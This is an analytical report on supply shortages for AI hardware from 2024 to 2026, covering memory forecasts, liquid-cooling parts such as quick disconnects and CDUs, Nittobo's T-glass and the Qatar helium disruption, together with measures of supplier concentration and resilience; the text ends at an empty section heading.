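SK Hynix reported in its results announcement that long-term agreements with 14 customers covered more than 50% of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (SK Hynix, 2026). Many news reports in October 2026 made the larger claim that the company had sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029.

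SK Hynix told investors that its supply through 2029 was "effectively sold out", but it was counting demand still under discussion as well as signed agreements, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Customers have signed for a little over half of the supply for 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix expects the discussions to fill the rest. It did not say how much of the 2029 supply is signed. It plans to keep the share of its output under long-term agreements about the same, so much of that output will remain outside them.

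SK Hynix says that the volumes under discussion reflect customers' real purchasing plans and are very likely to become orders. That may be true, but the company also has an interest in reassuring investors. In the study of chipmaking equipment by Terwiesch and colleagues, only about 53% of forecast orders became firm. Memory in a shortage is a different market, and the proportion could be much higher, but a monitor should record the signed and expected shares separately.

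SK Hynix said demand for HBM was double what it could supply, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit*. If customers made the same requests to Samsung and Micron, adding the three makers' figures would count some demand more than once.

### How long the shortage may last

The memory makers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix predicts that demand will exceed supply through 2030. According to Thomas's *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028*, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in November 2026 that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that the company had already sold 75% of its 2027 supply. Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts, but they have also seen signed contracts that outsiders cannot.

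Part of their case is that new supply will come slowly. In July 2026 TrendForce expected factories opening in 2027 to add substantial output only in 2028. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) adds that memory makers are deliberately limiting output after earlier gluts, and that each new AI service adds to the demand for memory instead of replacing an older one. SK Hynix has said it will add equipment in stages as customers confirm demand (The Korea Herald's *SK hynix rejects peak fears after record quarter*).

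TrendForce is less confident. On 27 November 2026 it predicted that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise more and more slowly in 2027, might level off in the second half, and would fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic scenario, the fall begins in the fourth quarter of 2027. The headline of 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* gives only the pessimistic date, which is a quarter earlier than the main forecast. Earlier that month, Bank of America had cited a TrendForce analyst's comments to support its view that memory might avoid a downturn in 2028.

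A glut can develop even while demand is growing. Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. If buyers wanted 15% more DRAM in 2026 than makers could supply, demand would have to grow by about 30% in two years, or 14% a year, to use all the new capacity. If it grew more slowly, the shortage would end and supply would exceed demand.

HBM could stay scarce for longer. If demand really is double the supply, a 50% increase in supply would leave a shortage even if demand didn't grow. But if a quarter of the requests were duplicates, the same increase would meet the rest. S&P Global cites Visible Alpha forecasts that the three makers will produce 7.6 times as many bits of HBM in 2030 as in 2025, and 2.3 times as many bits of DRAM and HBM together. For the overall shortage to last until 2030, demand would have to keep up with supply growth of about 18% a year.

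TrendForce names several reasons why demand might not keep up. Phone and PC makers are struggling to afford memory. Electricity shortages and stricter American policy could slow data centre construction, and new US export rules may reduce Chinese purchases. NVIDIA may also cut its financing for smaller cloud companies that rent out AI computing power, leaving them less to spend on servers. None of these had caused a general fall in DRAM demand by the end of November, and TrendForce still expected the industry's DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027.

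TrendForce's record is a reason to treat its dates with caution. It underestimated price rises during the upswing, and its forecast for HBM changed direction within two months. Its new forecast also extends more than a year ahead, much further than the quarterly forecasts that were so far off. The 2024 pessimists erred in the opposite direction, which suggests that turning points are hard to date even for people with good data.

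Memory prices showed the first signs of easing in late 2026, mostly in products that matter little for training. Spot prices of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, fell by about 20% in the weeks after mid-to-late October, according to TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*. The spot price of a common DDR4 chip fell by about 7% in three weeks, to $43.32, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання*. Its contract price still rose by 1.8% in November, to $28, according to Head Topics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환*. That left the spot price about 55% above the contract price, compared with roughly 70% at the start of the month. Spot prices of DDR5, which competes with HBM for production capacity, were still rising slightly.

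## The supply of liquid-cooling equipment since 2024

Buyers of cooling equipment have no daily published prices like those for DRAM, although a missing hose coupling can stop a rack from shipping just as missing memory can. Most of what outsiders know about cooling supply comes from sellers' remarks, the accounts of a few listed companies and research firms' estimates.

Demand grew faster than forecasters expected. In September 2024, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform and ASIC Chip Upgrades to Boost Liquid Cooling Penetration* predicted that liquid cooling's share would rise from about 10% in 2024 to over 20% in 2025. In August 2025, TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* put the share in AI data centres at 14% for 2024 and 33% for 2025. A parts maker relying on the earlier forecast would probably have built too little capacity.

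### Which parts can hold up a cluster

Heat passes from the cold plates on the chips, through quick disconnects and manifolds, to the coolant distribution unit (CDU) and then to the building's water loop. Chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers release it outdoors. In the McKinsey article *Beyond compute*, Zegeye, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) estimate the market for equipment for this last stage at $3–5 billion in 2025, compared with $2–3 billion for liquid cooling itself.

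The effect of a shortage depends on where the part is installed. Server makers fit cold plates and couplings at the factory, so a shortage of either keeps racks from shipping. Chillers and many coolant distribution units (CDUs) are installed separately at the data center. If they are late, racks can arrive on schedule but sit idle, and server shipment figures will not show the delay.

Developers can substitute for some liquid-cooling equipment. A building without a suitable water loop can use a "sidecar" coolant distribution unit, which stands beside the rack and releases the heat into the room's air. TrendForce expected sidecars to remain the main arrangement until about 2027. Developers can also buy less dense Blackwell servers that use air cooling, but these take up more floor space.

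Published lead times are scarce. The most specific comes from Joe Capes, chief executive of the CDU maker LiquidStack, who had heard that a big competitor was quoting one year, according to Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*. The article is undated, but it mentions an NVIDIA announcement that places it around April 2025. In early 2026, Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle* described CDU production as constrained at every major vendor. It gave a combined range of 40 to 128 weeks for networking, cooling and power equipment, but the 128-week figure is for large transformers. Its author works for the component distributor Fusion Worldwide.

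More recent accounts don't give lead times in weeks. In August, Dell'Oro Group said in *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Forecast to Reach $120 Billion by 2030* (2026) that delivery had replaced demand as the main uncertainty and that equipment lead times were a constraint. In *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*, Stevens (2026) reported a November interview in which Danfoss, a Danish maker of couplings, and one of its distributors described keeping parts in stock for rush orders.

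| Part | Main suppliers named by TrendForce | Latest evidence on delivery | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | Four: Asia Vital Components (AVC), Cooler Master, Boyd, Auras (August 2025) | Three of the four had expanded capacity; no lead time (August 2025) | Sells market research |
| Manifolds | Two: Cooler Master, Auras (September 2024) | No lead time | – |
| Quick disconnects | Four: CPC, Parker Hannifin, Danfoss, Stäubli (August 2025) | Stock kept for rush orders; no lead time (November 2026) | Sells the couplings |
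| CDUs | Three: Delta, Vertiv, Boyd (August 2025) | One year at one maker (about April 2025); constrained, no figure (early 2026) | Competes with that maker; distributes scarce components |
| Chillers | None | Constrained lead times for equipment in general; no figure (August 2026) | Sells market research |

TrendForce names the leading suppliers, so the full lists of approved suppliers are probably longer. Chillers serve a whole building rather than a particular accelerator. Their makers include Trane, Daikin and Munters, which also supply other kinds of buildings. Data on chillers are especially thin. Dell'Oro Group did not have a separate category for heat-rejection equipment until its figures for the first quarter of 2026.

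### The quick-disconnect shortage of 2024

On 30 April 2024, the American server maker Supermicro gave an early public sign of supply problems in its *SMCI Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that new products needed new components, especially for liquid cooling, and that the company could have delivered more without shortages. He expected the shortages to ease gradually.

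The trade press identified the part 11 weeks later. On 17 July, DIGITIMES published Lee and Strom's *Tight supply of UQDs becomes bottleneck for AI server liquid cooling*, which reported that universal quick disconnects had become scarce and might limit the growth of liquid-cooled AI servers. On 6 August, in Supermicro's *SMCI Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), Liang said that shortages, almost entirely of liquid-cooling parts, had pushed about $800 million of shipments from the June quarter into July. This equaled 15% of the quarter's revenue.

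A week later, TrendForce's *Quick Couplings’ Buying Surge Reportedly Leads to AI Server Component Shortage* (2024) relayed an explanation for the shortage from the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News. Each rack needs hundreds of couplings, so even a modest number of racks requires a large order. Seven companies dominated the market, sanctions restricted the two Chinese ones, and patents kept other companies out. Tom's Hardware's *Shortage of quick couplings for liquid cooling costs Supermicro $800 million* gave the same account but relied on the same newspaper report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

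Supermicro's own orders were probably part of the cause. In April it was preparing more than 1,000 liquid-cooled racks for three customers, for delivery by the end of June. At 300 couplings per rack, 1,000 racks would need 300,000 couplings. In August, Liang estimated the company had shipped at least 70–80% of the world's liquid-cooled racks in June and July. Supermicro's finance chief said the level of demand had surprised the company.

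A shortage of couplings was easy to miss in Supermicro's accounts. Revenue of $5.31 billion was within the company's forecast range. Days of inventory rose from 67 to 92 in the March quarter and were still at 82 in June. These high figures did not rule out a shortage. The inventory total does not show couplings separately, and a rack that lacks a few of them adds all its other parts to the total.

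Profit margins were a better indicator of supply problems. Supermicro's gross margin fell from 15.6% to 11.3% in the June quarter, and the finance chief attributed about half of the fall to higher supply costs, including payments for faster delivery. Half of the fall equals about $114 million on that quarter's revenue. But Supermicro reported the margin in August, when its own supply was already improving.

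The price of a coupling reportedly rose from $40 to $60, and some buyers offered more. The increase adds $6,000 to the cost of a rack with 300 couplings. Supermicro's racks held 64 accelerators each, so $6,000 was trivial compared with the cost of leaving a rack unfinished. A 50% price rise would therefore have done little to reduce demand, and even if the price had gone much higher, an observer could not have used it to work out how many couplings were missing.

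Liang said in August that many more of the parts had become available in July and August. Other buyers seem to have waited longer. TrendForce still described a shortage in late September and expected two Taiwanese makers, Lotes and Fositek, to help relieve it by the first half of 2025. Its news service also wrote that quick disconnects had "frequently been reported as out of stock" while the two companies went through validation.

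The end of the shortage is harder to date than its beginning, because manufacturers do not publish their inventories or lead times. TrendForce no longer mentioned a shortage in its August 2025 report. It named the same four Western suppliers as the year before and neither of the Taiwanese firms, so the established manufacturers may have provided much of the extra supply.

One of Danfoss's engineers told Stevens that the company now tries to avoid a repeat by producing more than its customers forecast and having distributors hold a minimum stock. This protects buyers but adds to the bullwhip effect, because Danfoss orders more from its own suppliers than its customers' forecasts require.

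### Leaks and overheating in early Blackwell racks

By the time couplings became easier to get, the racks were causing delays. In November 2024, DCD's *Nvidia redesigns 72 GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat* covered reports that NVIDIA had changed the design of its GB200 racks because the chips overheated. NVIDIA replied that "engineering iterations are normal and expected". A design fault in the Blackwell chip had already caused a delay of about three months.

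Dell announced its first GB200 delivery the same month, and TrendForce's news service prematurely took this as effectively dispelling worries about delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes overheating, leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips that disrupted production from the end of 2024. NVIDIA's Taiwanese partners said shipments began at the end of the first quarter of 2025. Reports of leaks continued into mid-2025 while demand stayed strong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*.

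In delivery data, a quality problem can look exactly like a shortage of parts. Suppose a server maker builds 100 racks a week, and 40 of each week's racks start to fail a leak test and need five weeks of repair. Shipments fall to 60 a week for five weeks, then return to 100 as 40 repaired racks ship each week alongside 60 new ones, with 200 racks always under repair. Shipments would follow the same pattern if the coupling maker instead delivered 40% too few couplings for five weeks and then recovered, leaving a backlog of 200 racks.

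The average customer waits two weeks longer whether the cause is leaks or a parts shortage, but the delays are distributed differently. With leaks, 60% of racks arrive on time and the rest are five weeks late, whereas a parts shortage delays every later customer by two weeks if the maker fills orders in turn. A buyer with detailed delivery records could distinguish the two causes, but an outsider with only monthly totals could not.

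Prices and suppliers' sales can also help distinguish a shortage of couplings from leaking racks. In a shortage, the price of couplings should rise and their makers should have little stock, whereas if racks leak, couplings keep arriving at the factory and the makers' sales do not fall. But repairs also use couplings, so a quality problem could cause a real shortage. If the server maker in the example replaced every coupling on the 40 faulty racks, it would need 40% more couplings each week.

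### Were CDUs scarce or plentiful?

Capes told Fierce Network in 2025 that demand for coolant distribution units (CDUs) was four to five times supply. The same year, the research firm Dell'Oro Group asked in an article's title whether the CDU market was becoming saturated. Shortage and saturation could coexist if the market has too many manufacturers overall but too few that large buyers trust.

The ratio of four or five is hard to believe as a measure of firm orders. If orders arrived at 4.5 times the rate of output, the backlog would grow by 3.5 weeks of production every week. Starting from an empty order book, the wait would reach one year after about 15 weeks and three and a half years after 12 months. Capes described a competitor's one-year wait as long, and reports from 2026 describe constrained supply but don't mention waits of several years. The ratio probably included enquiries and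 plans that buyers had placed with several makers or never turned into orders.

Capes had made a similar claim in Fierce Network's *LiquidStack CEO*, which seems to date from autumn 2023, when he said that one customer planned to buy four times as much cooling capacity as the whole industry could supply. LiquidStack was then preparing to open a factory in Texas, and it had just doubled its American capacity when he made the later claim. An expanding company benefits if customers and investors expect a shortage.

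Revenue from direct liquid cooling, which includes CDUs and cold plates, rose 156% year over year in the second quarter of 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Maintains Strong Growth Trajectory* (2025). Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Expands 18 Percent Y/Y in 3Q 2025* reported 85% growth for the third quarter, with annual revenue on course to pass $2 billion. The slower growth could reflect weakening demand or factories running at full capacity.

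Growing backlogs suggest that factories were running at capacity. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Reaches $10.9 Billion in 4Q 2025* (2026) reported that backlogs were growing for both power and cooling equipment and that demand exceeded supply in most categories. In the first quarter of 2026, sales of cooling equipment of all kinds grew by nearly 50% and backlogs reached a record, according to Dell'Oro's *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Expands 28 Percent Y/Y in 1Q 2026* (2026).

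Dell'Oro Group also kept raising its forecasts. In mid-2025 it forecast direct liquid cooling sales of $5.8 billion in 2029, according to StorageNewsletter's *AI Build-Out to Propel Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market to $63.1 Billion* (2025). By January 2026, Dell'Oro Group (2026) expected liquid cooling sales of about $7 billion in 2029, though this figure may cover more products. If the market were saturated, forecasts and backlogs would normally shrink.

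The prices paid for CDU makers suggest that not every competent manufacturer can supply the big cloud companies, although there is no public series of prices for CDUs themselves. *The race to own liquid cooling for data centres* (Patel, 2026) describes a crowded market in which acquirers compete for a few firms with proven products and large customers. Eaton paid $9.5 billion for Boyd's thermal business, or 22.5 times its expected 2026 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Ecolab, a water-treatment company, agreed to pay $4.75 billion for CoolIT, and Trane bought LiquidStack.

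The evidence from 2026 therefore favours a shortage, though a much smaller one than Capes described. The market could still become saturated later, because LiquidStack, Vertiv and CoolIT have all expanded, nVent was doubling its production space for liquid cooling in Minnesota, and Dell'Oro Group expected growth in data-centre equipment sales to peak in 2026.

### What backlogs and monthly revenue can show

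Vertiv and some other listed equipment makers have published their backlogs and book-to-bill ratios, which TSMC does not do for packaging. But these figures usually cover the whole company, and Vertiv also sells power equipment, racks and services. Even a single order can be hard to classify. In late 2025, Munters won an order worth about $183 million that combined chillers, CDUs and air-cooling units.

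A backlog can also grow because customers' sites are delayed. Dell'Oro Group reported record backlogs and delays to some of the largest data-centre projects in the same quarter. Suppose a maker has $12 billion of orders and ships $3 billion a quarter. Dividing backlog by output gives an estimated wait of four quarters. But if a third of the orders are for sites that won't be ready for over a year, the maker can serve other customers first, and a new order might take less than three quarters. Dell'Oro Group calls the rise in backlogs a strong leading indicator for 2026. This is reasonable as a forecast of sales, but backlogs are a less reliable measure of waiting times.

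AVC and Auras are both listed in Taiwan and report revenue monthly, which gives a faster measure of cold-plate sales. A jump in their revenue suggests that server makers are building more liquid-cooled racks, but it doesn't show that the racks are finished. In mid-2024, cold-plate makers could have reported excellent sales while a lack of couplings held up the racks. AVC's revenue also covers several markets, because the company sells fans and other cooling products and is the parent of Fositek, the coupling maker.

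Takeovers are making the data worse. Boyd and LiquidStack now belong to much larger groups, whose accounts may not show cooling sales separately.

Published forecasts of coolant distribution unit (CDU) sales differ too much to guide plans for factory capacity. MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Coolant Distribution Units Market* and 360iResearch's *Coolant Distribution Unit for Data Centers Market* both put 2025 sales at slightly over $1 billion. For 2032, the first forecasts $7.74 billion, about four times the second's $1.88 billion.

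### Why cooling has no price survey like memory

A price survey needs many sales of the same product. DDR5 chips of the same type are much alike, so a research firm can ask several buyers what they paid and publish an average. Coolant distribution units (CDUs) vary far more. 360iResearch sorts them by ten characteristics, including capacity, type of fluid, operating temperature and voltage. Makers also sell them with installation and maintenance under private contracts, so two buyers could pay different prices for the same unit and both prices could be normal.

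Capes blames a lack of standards, saying that the equipment is changing too fast for industry bodies to keep up. A survey should become easier as designs settle. Quick disconnects are the most promising candidate because they already have an open specification. But these couplings have no actively traded spot market, and the reported price rise from $40 to $60 in 2024 came from a newspaper citing unnamed sources, not from regular measurements.

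### Many makers, few approved ones

A leak can ruin servers worth far more than the leaking part, so cloud companies specify which suppliers may provide the cooling components in their GB200 racks. A coupling from another supplier may be rejected even if it fits. NVIDIA also keeps a Recommended Vendor List.

Approval can apply to individual parts rather than whole companies. A Danfoss fact sheet (2024) lists seven part numbers that had qualified for the GB200. All seven appear to be quarter-inch couplings, although Danfoss offered its standard coupling in four sizes. An extra production line for half-inch couplings would increase the company's capacity but not the supply of those seven parts.

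Total capacity can far exceed usable supply. Suppose ten makers can each produce 100,000 couplings a month and buyers need 300,000. Total capacity is more than three times what buyers need. But if buyers accept only four of the makers, and each can devote 60% of its capacity to the approved parts, the usable supply is 240,000 a month, 20% less than buyers need.

Outsiders learn about approvals mostly from the makers' advertising. Parker describes its couplings as approved by the NVIDIA Partner Network, and Area Development's *First Person* mentions LiquidStack's place on the vendor list. Such notices can show that a company has entered the market but not how much it can produce, and a maker has no reason to advertise losing its approval. Coolant may need validation too. According to DCD's *Castrol ON PG25 cooling fluids validated for NVIDIA AI factory*, NVIDIA's review of two Castrol fluids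 also covered the supplier's business and the resilience of its supply chain.

The list of suppliers can grow within about a year. In 2024, TechPowerUp carried a TrendForce release that named Vertiv as the main CDU supplier for NVIDIA's AI systems, with Delta, CoolIT, Auras and Chicony still in testing. By September, TrendForce listed Delta alongside Vertiv, and in August 2025 it described Delta as the leader in sidecar CDUs. Fositek had submitted coupling samples by August 2024, and TrendForce expected it to become a supplier in the first half of 2025, five to ten months later. Adding a supplier this way is much faster than building a chip factory, but too slow for a buyer who starts looking only when couplings run out.

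## Glass cloth, helium and the effect of supplier concentration

Cooling parts have many makers, even if buyers approve only a few. Some materials further upstream have very few makers, and two of these materials ran short between 2024 and 2026. Demand for the glass cloth inside chip substrates slowly outgrew the capacity of one Japanese company. A war cut the world supply of helium, which chip factories need, by about 30% within days.

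### One company's glass cloth

The substrate under an accelerator has a core of resin reinforced with woven glass. Laminate makers soak the glass cloth in resin and bond it to copper foil, and substrate makers such as Ibiden build the wiring on top. If the core expands much more than the silicon when it heats up, the substrate warps and fine circuits can break. Nittobo (Nitto Boseki) makes a low-expansion cloth called T-glass to reduce this warping. TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026) gives its expansion as 2.8 parts per million per degree, which is close to silicon's 2.6.

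The Japanese newspaper Nikkei puts Nittobo's share of the T-glass market at roughly 90%, and DIGITIMES and Tom's Hardware give the same figure. According to ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*, the research firm Prismark estimated Nittobo's capacity in early 2026 at 500,000 square metres and that of four Taiwanese and Chinese rivals at 300,000–350,000 in total, which would give Nittobo only about 60% of their combined capacity. The two percentages probably measure different things. NVIDIA, Google and Amazon wanted only Nittobo's cloth, so the rivals' capacity added little to the supply for accelerators.

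The biggest buyers noticed the shortage first. Prismark dates it from the second half of 2024, when several large technology companies asked Nittobo to invest in more capacity. Wang and Wang date it from the end of 2024 in *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up*, but their article appeared in July 2025.

An early public sign of the glass cloth shortage came in May 2025, when Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, the leading supplier of materials for BT substrates, told customers that shipments would be late, as Wang, Han and Li reported in *TSMC's CoWoS boom squeezes substrates, stirs NAND pricing*. BT substrates are used in products such as the controllers of solid-state drives. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip boom sparks BT substrate materials shortage* reports that the company blamed shortages of low-expansion glass cloth and other materials, and that BT suppliers are near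 the bottom of the priority list for cloth. Customers with little bargaining power run short early, so their complaints can warn of a shortage that larger buyers have not yet felt or prefer not to discuss.

Chiang and Hsiao report in *Race for T-Glass heats up as AI giants lock in supply* that by June 2025, executives from NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft were visiting Nittobo frequently to secure supply. That autumn, Apple reportedly stationed staff at Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which depends on Nittobo's cloth, and it is also believed to have asked Japanese officials for help (MacRumors, *Apple Struggling With Key Material Shortage as AI Chips Drain Supply*, 2026).

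New supply is coming slowly. In August 2025 Japan's economy ministry approved a subsidy of up to ¥2.4 billion for Nittobo's ¥7.2 billion expansion in Fukushima, which will roughly triple capacity for low-expansion cloth, with deliveries from July 2027. A year later Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough" (TrendForce, *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*). In November 2026 the company added ¥20 billion of investment and set a new target of 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, or growth of about 38% a year (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). If demand for Nittobo's cloth grows faster than that, the shortage will get worse even if every production line opens on time.

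Rival suppliers could end the shortage sooner if buyers accept them. Asahi Kasei, another Japanese company, entered the market in April 2026. Apple has been working with Grace Fabric Technology, a small Chinese producer, and has asked Mitsubishi Gas Chemical to help oversee Grace's quality improvements. Progress is slow because the fibres must be extremely thin and free of defects, and nobody can repair the cloth once it is inside a substrate. Prismark expects Nittobo's share of capacity to fall to 55% by 2028. It forecasts that the shortage of Nittobo's own cloth will widen that year, while the shortage across all makers may ease. Wang (2026) reports in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* that Taiwan Glass is also short of capacity.

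### The sudden loss of Qatar's helium

Chip factories use helium for tasks such as cooling wafers and detecting leaks, and they have no good substitute for it. Gas companies extract it as a by-product of natural gas, so a gas plant that shuts down also stops producing helium. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025, all of it at the Ras Laffan industrial complex.

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Ras Laffan stopped production on 2 March after drone attacks, and on 4 March the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery obligations (Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*). Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the declaration to 2 March. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out. A later strike damaged the complex itself, on 18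 March according to Sinica Podcast's *Party Balloon Shortage*. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* reported that the helium lines could take years to rebuild.

Chipmaking regions depended on Qatar for helium to very different degrees. The figures for Taiwan come from Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026), and most of those for South Korea and Japan come from TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026). Sinica Podcast covers China.

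| Region | Dependence on Qatar in 2025 | Stocks reported in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 65% of helium imports | About four months secured by the government; four to six months at Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Taiwan | Nearly 88% of rare-gas imports | More than two months at TSMC |
| Japan | About 37% of helium imports | Enough until early May |
| Mainland China | Well over half of helium imports | Possibly only weeks at smaller factories |
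| United States | Net exporter of helium | No government stockpile |

Helium spot prices rose by 40–100% within weeks. A former industry executive told CBS News that they had tripled seven months into the war (*Helium is way more important than you might think*). Yet by late June the large chipmakers were reporting no significant effect on production. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, attribute this to long-term contracts, underground storage and the chipmakers' ability to outbid other users. Helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer, so even a tripled price adds little to their costs.

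Poorer customers bore more of the shortage. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American chipmaker, had three suppliers, one of which put it on allocation. In November a chemist said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any chip plants closing.

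American supply replaced part of the loss. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). CBS News reported that US helium exports had risen 70% since the war began. The US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), puts US exports in 2025 at 38 million cubic metres and Qatar's output at 63 million. If the 70% refers to volume, the increase is about 27 million cubic metres a year, or a little over 40% of Qatar's 2025 output.

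Stored helium also helped. Linde, the world's largest industrial-gas supplier, opened a cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 83 million cubic metres. When full, it could replace Qatar's output for about 16 months, but it may not have been full when the war began.

### Market share and the Herfindahl index

The largest supplier's market share is the simplest measure of concentration. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use in merger reviews, also reflects how the rest of the market is divided. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

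In Goodin's figures for 2025, the United States produces 44% of the world's helium, Qatar 34%, Russia 10%, Algeria 6% and three other countries a combined 6%. The concentration index by country is about 3,200. For T-glass, a 90% share of sales for Nittobo gives an index of at least 8,100, while Prismark's capacity figures give roughly 3,900–4,300, so using capacity instead of sales can halve the index.

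The concentration index depends just as much on which buyer is measured. Taiwan took nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, so its index was at least 7,700, more than twice the world figure. Anyone following Taiwan's customs data could have seen this dependence grow, although the customs category mixes helium with other gases.

These numbers don't measure the chance that a supplier will fail. Helium was much less concentrated than T-glass by the index, but its supply fell more abruptly because all of Qatar's output came from one complex and was shipped through one strait. An index based on production sites or shipping routes would have reflected that risk better than one based on companies.

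### Time to survive and time to recover

David Simchi-Levi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues developed a way to study disruptions without estimating how likely they are. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and Wei describe part of it in *From Superstorms to Factory Fires* (2014). Time to recover is how long a supplier needs to return to full output after a disruption. Time to survive, which the group added in later work with Ford, is how long the customer can keep meeting demand without that supplier. A customer is exposed if its time to survive is shorter than the supplier's time to recover.

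If a factory has ten weeks of stock and its sole supplier needs 26 weeks to recover from an outage, the factory will run for ten weeks and then stand idle for 16.

If a second supplier can provide 40% of the factory's needs, the stock has to cover only the other 60%, so it lasts 10 / 0.6 = 16.7 weeks. For the remaining 9.3 weeks, the factory runs at 40% of capacity and loses output equal to about 5.6 full weeks. To avoid any loss, it would need either 26 weeks of stock with no second supplier, or 10 weeks of stock and a second supplier able to cover at least 62% of its needs (1 − 10/26).

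A similar calculation can be made for South Korea. If Samsung and SK Hynix had stored enough helium for four to six months of normal use and kept receiving 35% of their supply, their stocks would have lasted six to nine months, until between early September and early December. In October QatarEnergy was still extending its force majeure into early December, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026). Stocks alone might not have been enough, but they gave the companies months to find new suppliers.

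Stock figures given in months can be ambiguous about whether they refer to purchases or total use, which changes how long the stock would last. TSMC has more than two months of helium and recovers 80–90% of what it uses at its leading factories. If "two months" means two months of purchases, the stock would last two months. If it means two months of total use, and recycling supplies 85% of that use, the stock would last over 13 months.

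Recovery times are even harder to estimate. EnterpriseAM reports that two of Qatar's gas-processing units, which account for about 17% of the country's capacity, will be out for three to five years. QatarEnergy's chief executive said that operations could return to normal within weeks of the strait reopening. Both statements may be true, since most of the plant was intact and mainly needed a way to ship its gas. A customer would have to predict the course of the war to plan around a single recovery time.

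The method works less well for a gradual shortage like that of T-glass, because Nittobo never stopped deliveries and there was no outage to survive. T-glass buyers instead needed to compare growth in demand with growth in capacity, and they had two to three years between the first signs of shortage and the first large expansion. Helium buyers had no such warning, but they could measure their dependence on Qatar long before the attack and so could prepare by holding stock.

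### Suppliers that buyers do not know they share

Companies usually know their direct suppliers but know much less about those suppliers' own suppliers. NVIDIA has supply agreements with four substrate makers, which may protect it if one of them fails. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all four would fail in that year would be about six in a million. But if all four relied on glass cloth from the same company, and that company had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing all four would be at least 5%.

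Operations researchers call this a diamond-shaped supply chain, because it branches out from the buyer to several suppliers, then narrows to one firm. Ang, Iancu and Swinney model it in *Disruption Risk and Optimal Sourcing in Multitier Supply Networks* (2017) and find that a manufacturer whose direct suppliers buy from the same suppliers should rely less on extra stock and multiple direct suppliers, and more on getting its direct suppliers to protect themselves against disruption. Apple's work with Mitsubishi Gas Chemical is an example.

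Tax records have let researchers map such dependence across a whole country. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2022), Diem, Borsos and colleagues used value-added-tax data on more than 90,000 Hungarian firms to simulate the failure of each firm and trace the effects to its customers and suppliers. Only 0.035% of the firms, or about 32, were extremely risky, and the failure of any one of them would have affected about 23% of national output. A firm's position in the network, rather than its size, explained its risk.

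Those results depend on assumptions about which inputs a firm can replace, because the tax records show payments but not which goods were bought. The records also leave out links between foreign companies, which make up most of the accelerator supply chain.

Studies of real disasters support the general finding. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) found that American firms lost sales when natural disasters hit their suppliers, especially suppliers of specialised inputs, and that the losses spread to the firms' other suppliers. A shortage of T-glass could spread losses to memory makers in the same way, because accelerator designers cannot use their HBM without a substrate.

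Spending is a poor guide to these risks. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that Ford bought relatively little from the supplier sites whose loss would hurt it most. A monitor who ranked inputs by cost would put helium near the bottom.

### How concentration helps an observer

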